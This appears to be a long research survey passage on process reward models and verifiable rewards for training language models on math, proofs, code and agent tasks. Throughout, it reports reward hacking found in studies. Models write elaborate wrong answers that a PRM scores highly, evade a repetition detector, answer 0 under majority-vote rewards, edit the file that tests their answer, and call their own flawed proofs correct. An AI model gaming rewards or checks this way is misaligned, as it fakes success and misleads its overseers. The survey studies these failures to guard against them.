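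When the reward was a Skywork PRM's score for the last step, the same policy learned to write elaborate wrong solutions. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To measure how much of the gain came from wording, the team rephrased the solutions without changing the mathematics. On AIME 2025, the mean reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rephrasing, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had usually changed a larger Skywork PRM's score by less than 0.1, so a test on ordinary solutions could easily miss this weakness. But a 1.5B model solves very few AIME problems, so these runs had little correct reasoning to reinforce. Easier problems might have produced a less extreme result.

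### Exploiting the answer checker

Outcome rewards can fail too. In one run on Qwen2.5-7B that combined process and outcome rewards, Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards. Up to step 360, all highly repetitive solutions had wrong answers. At step 361 the answer checker passed some long, repetitive solutions, and by step 365 rewards and accuracy had collapsed. The team then withheld the reward from solutions that a repetition detector flagged, but the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms that the detector missed. The doubled process rewards may have contributed to the collapse, so the run is weak evidence about training on answers alone. By contrast, R1-Zero improved greatly over 10,400 steps of training on checked answers and formatting.

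Weaker checks are easier to exploit. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced the answer key with a majority vote, rewarding a solution for agreeing with the model's other solutions. By step 846, a 3-billion-parameter model gave 0 as its final answer to unrelated science problems and received the full reward. In one case, its reasoning reached the correct answer of 68.4 grams before it answered 0.

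*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used an arithmetic task in which the model could earn the reward by editing the file that tests its answer. To prevent this, the paper added a second reward from a *discriminator*, a separate model trained to distinguish the first model's outputs from human demonstrations. Training with both rewards produced very little cheating, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained the cheat. The discriminator probably helps because once the model cheats often, cheating becomes an easy way to identify its outputs.

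A sound checker still rewards false positives such as solution B. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that final-answer rewards encourage models to guess an answer and then verify it, because a correct guess receives the same reward as a derivation. The paper didn't test this with a training experiment.

### DeepSeek's verdict on process reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra compute and complicates the pipeline. The paper still considers PRMs good at reranking solutions and guiding search, and adds that its failure doesn't prove they can't work. It gives no accuracy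 figures for the attempt.

In PURE, every run trained with a PRM alone eventually failed, which supports the claim about reward hacking in that setting. Adding checked answers for 800 of 8,000 problems kept a 7B model stable, but the runs lasted only 500 to 1,000 steps. R1-Zero trained for at least ten times as long, and PURE doesn't establish that combining PRM rewards with checked answers would stay stable for that long. PRIME makes retraining the PRM easier, but only where every problem has a known answer.

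Steps are hard to define, as the model that stopped writing blank lines shows. The argument about labels is weaker for mathematics than elsewhere, since PRM800K was good enough for PURE to match the answer check. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried several ways of dividing solutions into steps and scoring them, including model judges and fixed rules. None gave a useful training signal on either of two datasets, and the few plausible rewards were specific to one kind of task.

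DeepSeek also had reliable answer checks for its reasoning problems, so the main benefit a PRM could have offered was faster training. Given the added compute and risk, leaving it out was reasonable. PURE gives a better reason to use PRMs when only some of the problems have known answers.

### Using the PRM as a filter

A PRM can also filter the solutions used for training, while the answer check alone sets their rewards. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this method PROF (Process Consistency Filter). PROF samples more solutions than it needs, ranks the correct and incorrect ones separately by average step score, and keeps the highest-scoring correct ones. PROF-Both keeps the lowest-scoring incorrect solutions, while PROF-Pos picks incorrect ones at random. The filter also marks down correct solutions that have only one step or very many, which guards against two of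 the known exploits.

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to the class problem. Six, including solution B, end in the correct answer, 16, and two end in 12. If PROF keeps four, it keeps two of each to balance them. B stays out of training if the PRM ranks at least two of the other five solutions ending in 16 above it.

Ye and colleagues compared PROF with GRPO on the answer check and with a *blended* reward that adds the average step score to the outcome. Average accuracy on five benchmarks, in percent, was:

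| Model | GRPO | Blended reward | PROF-Pos | PROF-Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

The blended reward did worse than ignoring the PRM on all three models. Solutions became longer and more repetitive because padding can raise the average step score. For example, two steps with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 average 0.65, but adding eight trivial steps at 0.98 raises the average to 0.91. Under PROF, padding can help a correct solution survive the filter but can't raise its reward. PROF's gains are modest, and PROF-Both did worse than GRPO on the Llama model, where the PRM came from a different model family. PROF also has to generate and score extra solutions, but it still led GRPO by almost two points when both used the same amount of compute.

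The PROF filter also works with rejection sampling. RAFT++, which trains only on correct answers, averaged 37.8% with eight samples per problem and 39.3% when PROF chose four of the eight.

The filter is only moderately good at removing flawed reasoning. Before training, a Claude model found flaws in the reasoning behind 26% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's correct answers. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the correct answers removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% expected from dropping half at random. About 18% of the remaining answers were flawed. After training, the Claude model found flaws in 8% of GRPO's correct answers on the test problems and 6% of PROF's. Training on answers alone may therefore have removed most of the flaws, although the figures before and after training come from different samples.

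### Letting the outcome dominate

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep the PRM's score in the reward but limit what a wrong solution can gain from it. Their method, PROGRS, adds a process bonus to the usual GRPO advantage:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\, \tilde{S}_i$$

For a correct solution, the bonus $\tilde{S}_i$ is the PRM's score for the whole solution. For a wrong one, it is that score minus the average for all wrong solutions to the same problem. In the paper's example, a fluent solution to a maximisation problem assumes without justification that all four variables are equal and gets the wrong answer. Its PRM score is 0.736 and the average for wrong solutions is 0.643, so its bonus is only 0.093.

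PROGRS raised a 1.5B model to 74.9% on MATH-500 with eight solutions per problem. DAPO, a GRPO variant that used only the answer check, reached 69.7% with sixteen. PROGRS scored 67.8% without the subtraction, so adding the raw PRM score was worse than using no PRM.

Subtracting one average from every solution to a problem, as an ordinary baseline does, leaves the expected gradient unchanged and only reduces noise. The paper argues that the same is true of its method, but PROGRS subtracts the average only from the wrong solutions. This widens the gap between right and wrong, which on average has the same effect as a larger reward for right answers. The paper's comparison fits this explanation. With four solutions per problem, subtracting one average from all of them gave 63.8% on MATH-500, while PROGRS reached 74.1%.

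PROGRS can also learn from problems that GRPO skips because every solution is wrong, but on those problems it reinforces the wrong solutions that the PRM scores higher. This may matter more with larger models or harder tests. With a 7B policy, PROGRS led 81.5% to 77.3% on MATH-500, but a run with only outcome rewards led on both AIME tests and on AMC23, where it scored 66.0% to PROGRS's 57.0%.

A simple PRM filter reached only 63.0% on MATH-500 in the same study. The filter started with only four solutions per problem, whereas PROF draws extra samples before discarding any, so this result doesn't contradict PROF's.

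Combining the two kinds of reward also worked best for research agents in *Dr.Credit* (2026). Dropping the process reward lowered the average score by 3.5 points, and using only the process reward for the research turns lowered it by 2.3.

### Reducing the process reward during training

Step rewards may be most useful early, before the model has learned to exploit them. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested this on agents that edit film trailers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates on 716 tasks such as choosing shots, ordering them, and adding sound and transitions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each turn. The outcome score came from fixed rules, a different Gemini model, or both.

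One run kept the weight of the process reward at 0.5 throughout, while another lowered it to zero between updates 20 and 30.

| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Attempts cut off by a limit (%) | Tool calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5 | 61.4 |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3 | 52.2 |
| Fixed process weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1 | 165.8 |
| Decayed process weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2 | 99.5 |

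With a fixed weight on the process reward, the agent inspected more frames and called more tools, which the judge rewarded, but it often ran out of its allowance before delivering anything. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome score fell. Decaying the weight preserved much of the extra inspection and let the agent finish most tasks. Nearly all of the benefit over outcome-only training came from the Fine Cut task. On the other three tasks, the average was 0.568 with the decaying weight and 0.559 with outcome-only training.

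Zhao and colleagues chose the decay period after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, so the result may overstate how well the method works, and a different task would probably need a different schedule. DeepSeek limited exposure by adding a learned reward late instead of phasing one out. In the last stage of R1's training, it used a learned reward for helpfulness only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. Both teams needed another measure of success to notice when the learned reward had stopped being useful.

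## Proofs, code and agents: tasks without a simple answer key

Most of the methods so far use an answer checker at some stage, but a proof has no final answer to compare. Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, and a model writes two attempts:

- **Proof P.** Write the numbers as $2m+1$ and $2n+1$. Their sum is $2(m+n+1)$, which is even.
- **Proof Q.** Write the numbers as $2n+1$ and $2n+1$. Their sum is $2(2n+1)$, which is even.

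Proof Q uses the same $n$ for both numbers, so it covers only the case where they are equal. Both attempts reach the required conclusion, but the problem states that conclusion in advance, so any bad proof could reach it too. A grader therefore has to judge the argument itself.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained only on final answers often write invalid proofs and approve incorrect ones with obvious flaws. They therefore trained a grader for proofs written in ordinary language and used its scores to train a solver.

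### A grader for proofs, and a check on its criticisms

The team collected 17,503 contest problems, mostly from olympiads and team selection tests. A model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians scored a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a generally sound one with small errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and one with a fatal error or serious gap scores 0. Proof P would score 1, and Proof Q would probably score 0.

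The grader reads the problem and the proof, without a reference solution. It lists the faults it finds and then gives a score $s'$. If the mathematicians' score is $s$, the grader's reward is $1 - |s' - s|$, or 0 if its response is in the wrong format. For Proof Q, a score of 0.5 would receive a reward of 0.5.

This reward has a loophole. A grader that gives Proof Q a 0 because "$2n+1$ isn't always odd" earns full reward for a false criticism. To close it, mathematicians also scored the grader's critiques, and the team trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to predict those scores. The meta-verifier judges whether the faults exist and whether they justify the grader's score. The grader's reward then became

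$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(1 - |s' - s|\big) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

The meta-verifier's average quality score for the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also supplied part of the training reward, so the grader may partly have learned to get high scores from it rather than to write better critiques.

### Rewarding the solver for judging itself

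At first, the solver's reward was simply the grader's score. When the team asked the solver to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the grader easily found flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \Big(0.76\, s + 0.24\, \big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\, R_{\text{meta}}\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the grader's score for the proof, $s'$ is the solver's own score, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ rates the solver's written self-assessment. If that assessment gets full marks whenever the two scores agree, the rewards are:

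| Grader's score | Solver's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The solver gets a higher reward for admitting that a proof fails than for defending it, and the highest for fixing the proof before submitting it. But the reward measures honesty only by whether the solver agrees with the grader, so if the grader misses the error in Proof Q, the solver gets the full reward for calling the proof flawless.

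As the solver improves, its errors become harder to find, so the grader needs new training examples. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by running the grader many times on each proof. Whenever a run reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks the criticism several times and accepts it if most of the checks confirm it. The proof gets the lowest score given in any critique if enough critiques with that score are accepted, or a 1 if no criticism is accepted. They discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

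Repetition helps because the grader needs to find a flaw only once. If it notices a subtle flaw in 20% of its readings, one reading misses it 80% of the time, but 16 independent readings all miss it only about 3% of the time ($0.8^{16}$). Repetition can't help with a flaw that the grader never notices. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and in spot checks they agreed well with expert judgment. Between rounds, the team used rejection-sampling fine-tuning to combine the grading and proving abilities in one model.

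### Competition results

For each of the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and graded each one 64 times, or 4,096 gradings in the first round. It then used the criticisms from the gradings to revise the best proofs, stopping when one proof passed all 64 gradings or after 16 rounds.

Mathematicians marked the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. At the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad it solved four and earned partial credit for a fifth. Both were gold-medal results. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 gradings, and on the other problems it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

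These results are good evidence for the whole system, but they don't separate the effect of the self-assessment reward from that of the heavy computation. The paper also reports that the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems with one attempt at a time. That comparison is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own grader scored the results, and the solver had been trained to score well with it.

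### Later proof graders

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, trained a similar grader for university mathematics, starting from a 35-billion-parameter model and using about 2,000 proofs annotated by experts. Most of these proofs contained errors, which could have taught the grader to reject too many proofs, so the team added about 1,200 proofs that models had corrected by following the experts' suggestions.

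The experts here read each proof to the end, whereas PRM800K's annotators stopped at the first wrong step. Because the first mistake in a long proof is often harmless, the experts distinguished errors that invalidate the proof from those that a small correction would fix. The meta-verifier's task is also easier than that of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, because it compares each critique with an expert's written analysis. It agreed with expert assessments 96.7% of the time.

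The finished system reads each proof eight times independently and accepts it only if it passes every reading. If a flawed proof passed a single reading 60% of the time and a valid proof 95% of the time, the flawed proof would pass all eight 1.7% of the time and the valid one 66% of the time. The rule therefore suits a grader that accepts too many flawed proofs.

Leniency was common among general models. Kong and colleagues tested them on 888 proofs by language models, and used their own grader to mark the models' proofs of 245 other problems:

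| Model | Undergraduate proofs, score | Doctoral-exam proofs, score | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs rejected (%) | Flawed proofs rejected with a sound explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 64.5 | 48.9 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 40.0 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 17.8 | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |

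Claude Opus 4.8 wrote better undergraduate proofs than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but rejected only about half as many flawed ones. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections lacked a sound explanation, a fault DeepSeek's meta-verifier was meant to correct. The test overstates how often these models would err on ordinary proofs, because the team kept proofs on which another grader had given inconsistent verdicts. Stronger models have also appeared since the paper came out in July 2026.

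### Formal proofs

A *proof assistant* removes the need for a learned grader. It is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, and the best-known ones are Lean and Isabelle. Solution A to the class problem might look like this in Lean:

```
theorem girls (b g : Nat) (h1 : g = 2 * b) (h2 : b + g = 24) : g = 16 := by
  have h3 : 3 * b = 24 := by omega
  have h4 : b = 8 := by omega
  omega
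```

The first line states the problem, with $b$ boys and $g$ girls. Each later line is a step, and `omega` is a built-in procedure that proves facts about whole-number arithmetic. Lean's *kernel*, a small core program, checks every inference against fixed logical rules, regardless of who or what wrote it. Solution B would need the line `3 * g = 24`, meaning that girls are one third of the class. Lean would report an error there, even though B's final answer is 16.

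Proofs that Lean accepts can become training data, just as correct answers do in RFT. Developers can also use acceptance as the reward in reinforcement learning. The survey by Yang and colleagues counts formal acceptance among the rewards that don't require a person to judge each new solution. FoVer used Isabelle to label steps for PRMs, and two papers from 2026 use Lean for process supervision. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* applies it to formal proofs, and *LeanPRM* uses it to check proofs written in ordinary language.

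Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. If someone wrote `b = 2 * g` by mistake, making boys twice as numerous as girls, Lean would accept a correct proof that there are 8 girls. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from a contradiction. If the statement said 25 pupils instead of 24, no whole number of boys would fit, and Lean would accept a proof that there are 1,000 girls.

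When models translate problems into Lean automatically, some mistranslated statements will be easier to prove than the originals. Keeping only accepted proofs could therefore increase the share of mistranslations in the training data. Filtering by final answer in RFT similarly keeps false positives.

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for finding formal proofs, reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad but needed a lot of computation. Shao and colleagues note that newer systems find many more valid formal proofs with the same computation, because models have improved at the informal reasoning that guides the search. ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems in Lean, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2 solved in ordinary language.

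Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) has since presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. The mathematical argument follows a 1995 exposition of the original proof, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been formalizing a more modern proof himself.

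Lean can't check everything, so Anthropic still had to verify the theorem's statement and the proof's axioms. 量子位's *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, a Chinese press report, says that a program confirmed that the statement was identical to the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The proof also uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The axioms need checking because Lean lets users add their own, and a proof could assume its conclusion as one.

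Comparing statements is harder for some theorems. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists every basic building block of finite symmetry. The list has 18 infinite families and 26 exceptional groups, each needing its own definition. If one definition included too many groups, the theorem would be weaker than intended, but Lean would still accept its proof. Formalizing the proof also revealed 34 noteworthy places where the published version, which specialists had relied on for decades, needed correction or a different argument.

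Little is public about how the model behind the Fermat proof was trained. The Chinese report describes it as a general-purpose internal research model, roughly as capable as Claude Fable 5.1, rather than a specialised prover. The proof therefore shows what such a model can do with Lean as its checker, but it isn't evidence for any particular training method.

### Tests for code, and graders trained on mathematics

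The usual outcome check for code is a set of tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Suppose a program should take a class size $n$ and return the number of girls, given that there are twice as many girls as boys. If the only test uses $n = 24$, a program that always returns 16 will pass. A second test with $n = 30$, where the answer is 20, would fail it. Tests can therefore have false positives too, but adding tests is often easier than checking an argument line by line. ReST-EM used tests as its filter and raised PaLM 2's accuracy on APPS by about six points.

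When no tests are available, a step grader can help to choose among programs. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, asked whether that grader has to train on code. They trained two PRMs from the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. One used PRM800K and Math-Shepherd's data, and the other used model-written solutions to programming problems, with step labels from a language model. Each then chose among sampled programs from three generators. Accuracy on four coding benchmarks, in percent, was:

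| Generator | Selection method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | majority vote | 81.5 | 73.7 | 15.6 | 50.7 |
| | mathematics PRM | 86.0 | 77.3 | 22.6 | 54.2 |
| | code PRM | 84.2 | 78.6 | 18.7 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | majority vote | 85.8 | 77.6 | 28.2 | 59.4 |
| | mathematics PRM | 91.5 | 78.8 | 30.3 | 60.1 |
| | code PRM | 89.0 | 78.4 | 29.7 | 60.1 |
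| QwQ-32B-Preview | majority vote | 86.8 | 76.0 | 40.1 | 54.6 |
| | mathematics PRM | 89.6 | 76.2 | 41.9 | 54.2 |
| | code PRM | 86.0 | 79.6 | 41.9 | 53.1 |

The mathematics PRM did at least as well as the code PRM in ten of the twelve comparisons. The gains over majority voting were largest for the weakest generator. Neither PRM helped QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, on BigCodeBench, where a single program without selection scored 54.3%.

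Chen and colleagues conclude that PRMs generalize well from mathematics to code. Another explanation is that the base model could already judge code, and either kind of training only taught it to output a score. Comparing the PRMs with the untrained base model as a grader would help decide between these explanations. Poor labels may also have weakened the code PRM, since a language model wrote all of them, whereas half of the mathematics data had human labels. The benchmarks measure how well a PRM selects programs, and the Qwen study found that in mathematics this kind of selection ability can differ greatly from the ability to locate errors.

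### Steps for agents

An *agent* is a model that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a website or a computer's command line. A step is usually one turn, which consists of the model's reasoning and an action, such as a search or a shell command. The environment then responds with a new page, an output or an error message. The boundaries between steps are clearer than in a written solution, and a model can't merge steps by leaving out blank lines. A grader can also look at what happened after each action. But a task can take hundreds of turns, so a single reward at the end gives little information about which turns mattered.

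*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* calls its method iStar. Its implicit PRM, $\pi_\phi$, trains with the DPO loss on pairs of better and worse attempts, and gives each action $a_t$ the reward

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, x)}$$

where $o_{1:t}$ is what the agent has observed so far and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the previous version of the policy. The method standardizes these rewards across all actions in a group of attempts at the same task. It then adds the result, multiplied by a weight, to the usual advantage for the whole attempt. A useful search in a failed attempt can thus get a smaller penalty than the mistake that followed.

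The paper tested iStar on WebShop, where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description, and on VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. RLOO is a method related to GRPO that uses the average reward of the other attempts as the baseline for each attempt. GiGPO is an earlier method that compares actions taken in identical states.

| Training | WebShop success (%) | VisualSokoban success (%) |
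|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 14.1 |
| GRPO, outcome only | 80.1 ± 1.7 | 85.6 ± 2.8 |
| RLOO, outcome only | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| PRIME | 81.5 ± 1.8 | not tested |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

Step rewards added nine points to RLOO on WebShop and five on VisualSokoban, but outcome rewards alone had already produced most of the improvement. On WebShop, iStar's lead over GiGPO is within the variation between the three runs. PRIME's token-level rewards added little there, perhaps because, as the paper argues, rewards for single tokens are too noisy over long attempts.

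The method needs only a ranking of attempts, so it also works without an exact check of success. SOTOPIA simulates social conversations in which each participant has a private goal. There, the method raised goal completion by up to 48% when the agent talked to GPT-4o. GPT-4o also judged the results, so this is weaker evidence than a completed purchase or a solved puzzle.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an explicit grader instead. The grader votes +1, 0 or −1 on each action based on the action and the environment's response, and the average vote is added to the outcome reward. An agent that calls tools to solve AIME problems scored 0.25 with the grader and 0.19 with outcome rewards alone. On graphical-interface tasks, the scores were 0.33 with the grader and 0.31 without it. Even the larger gain amounts to about two of AIME's 30 problems, and the interface tasks were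 in the training set. The grader also needs extra hardware, which a gain of 0.02 may not justify.

Agents can also learn from partial credit without any step rewards. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a Linux terminal, on tasks that come with several automatic checks. The reward is the number of checks passed, divided by 20:

$$r = \frac{P}{20}$$

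The paper calls this a dense process reward, but the agent receives it only once, at the end. A second network then estimates how much each part of the attempt contributed. An agent that passes 10 of 20 checks on a hard task gets 0.5, and one that passes all 4 checks on an easy task gets 0.2. The developers score the number of checks passed instead of the share because they designed harder tasks to have more checks, each meant to represent a similar amount of work.

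On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the success rate rose from 49.4% after supervised fine-tuning to 64.0% after reinforcement learning. An earlier run that rewarded only complete success reached 47.2%, but it started from the weaker base model, used different tasks and had a poorly prepared second network. We therefore can't credit the difference to the reward alone.

Most of the improvement came on medium tasks, where success rose from 58% to 78%, compared with a rise from 30% to 33% on hard tasks. The average number of turns across the benchmark tripled, from 31.5 to 94.4. On six failed tasks that the developers examined, the agent used between 164 and 473 turns before running out of time. In earlier experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, the number of turns had grown without limit, much as tool calls did in the film-trailer study. A length penalty didn't stop the growth, so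 the developers left it out for the large model and monitored the number of turns.

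## New ability or better use of old ability: how to read the reported gains

Most of the gains so far are in single-attempt accuracy. A model can raise that score by solving problems it could never solve before, or by more reliably solving problems it already solved occasionally. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, its pass@100 is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. Training that lifts the single-attempt rate to 90% adds 85 points to pass@1 but only 0.6 to pass@100. Researchers call this gain in reliability *sharpening*, and they use pass@k at large $k$ to distinguish it from new ability.

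Pass@1 and pass@100 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts before training, and afterwards solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second in none. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while average pass@100 falls from 99.4% to 50%.

### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which is reinforcement learning on checked answers. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They drew 128 samples per problem on most tests and 1,024 on AMC23 and AIME. The trained models led at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them at larger $k$ on every benchmark. On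 Minerva Math, the 32B base model led by about nine points at $k = 128$. Results were similar on coding and visual problems.

The team also followed Qwen2.5-7B through GRPO training on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 in percent.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, training problems | Omni-MATH, test problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
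| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

By step 150, the model had made most of its pass@1 gain on the test problems, and its pass@256 had fallen almost not at all. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. Another algorithm, Reinforce++, finished slightly above the base model at $k = 256$ on all three sets, so the claim that base models consistently score higher at large $k$ is too strong for short training runs.

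Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model can already produce every line of reasoning the trained model uses. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, however, the trained model solved one that its starting model didn't. Unlike reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k at every $k$.

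### Lucky guesses

False positives inflate pass@k. In the class problem, pass@3 falls from 0.83 to 0.71 if the reasoning must also be right, because B, one of the four solutions ending in 16, has faulty reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues call this stricter measure CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for a reasoning trace.

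They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and had an 8B model judge each solution several times. When only final answers counted, the base model caught up. On the stricter measure, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $K$ up to 1,024. Its advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, and it showed no improvement on Minerva Math.

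Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding answers should favour sound reasoning. Suppose a share $p$ of solutions is sound, sound reasoning reaches the right answer with probability $\alpha$, and flawed reasoning does so with a lower probability $\beta$. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \;\text{ for sound solutions} \qquad \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \;\text{ for flawed ones}$$

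where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $p = 0.3$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, these are +1.00 and −0.43. Flawed reasoning therefore becomes rarer on average, but a particular flaw that always reaches the right answer, like B's, still gets a positive advantage. The argument also applies only to sound solutions that the model already samples, so by itself it describes sharpening.

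Yue and colleagues had already checked for guessing by reading the 7B models' solutions that reached the correct answer on the hardest AIME problems. They found at least one sound solution for five of six problems with the base model and four of six with the trained one. Guesses probably inflate both curves, but six problems are too few to show by how much. Wen and colleagues' larger comparison depends on an 8B judge, and a problem can count as solved if the judge wrongly approves one of 1,024 solutions. Their trained model still scored well when the judge had to approve a solution on every reading.

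Programs that must pass a set of tests are harder to guess than AIME answers, which are whole numbers below 1,000. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 7B model's pass@k on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench v6 by about 10% at every $k$ up to 1,024. In its follow-up, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), the gain on AIME 2025 shrank from 8.3% at $k = 8$ to 1.2% at $k = 128$, but a 5% gain remained on the coding test. Yue and colleagues found the opposite on an earlier version of LiveCodeBench with other models, so the training recipe must matter as well as the chance of guessing.

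Singh and colleagues reported higher pass@k after ReST-EM, as did Setlur and colleagues with progress rewards. Such gains are compatible with sharpening unless $k$ is very large. For example, raising a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 10% lifts pass@16 from 15% to 81%, even though the model could already solve the problem.

### Longer training and unfamiliar tasks

ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning, suggested that earlier experiments were too short and covered too few subjects for real exploration to begin. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL found new reasoning patterns after training but also reported some loss in pass@k.

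Training longer on a single dataset doesn't seem to help. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on OlympiadBench and Minerva Math rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They blame updates on problems the model can already solve. If a problem's success rate is $p$, a small increase in $p$ raises its pass@k in proportion to

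$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For $k = 256$, this factor is 256 at $p = 0$, about 20 at $p = 0.01$, and practically zero at $p = 1/8$. A problem with one success in eight samples therefore has almost no room to improve at $k = 256$. Standard training still updates on it, and each update concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often.

When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight samples failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Xiong and colleagues found that such problems harm plain Reinforce, but they measured training reward, which corresponds to pass@1. A method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successful samples raised pass@1 on OlympiadBench from 28.5% to 37.1% and left pass@256 at 78.5%, while plain Reinforce cut it to 68.7%.

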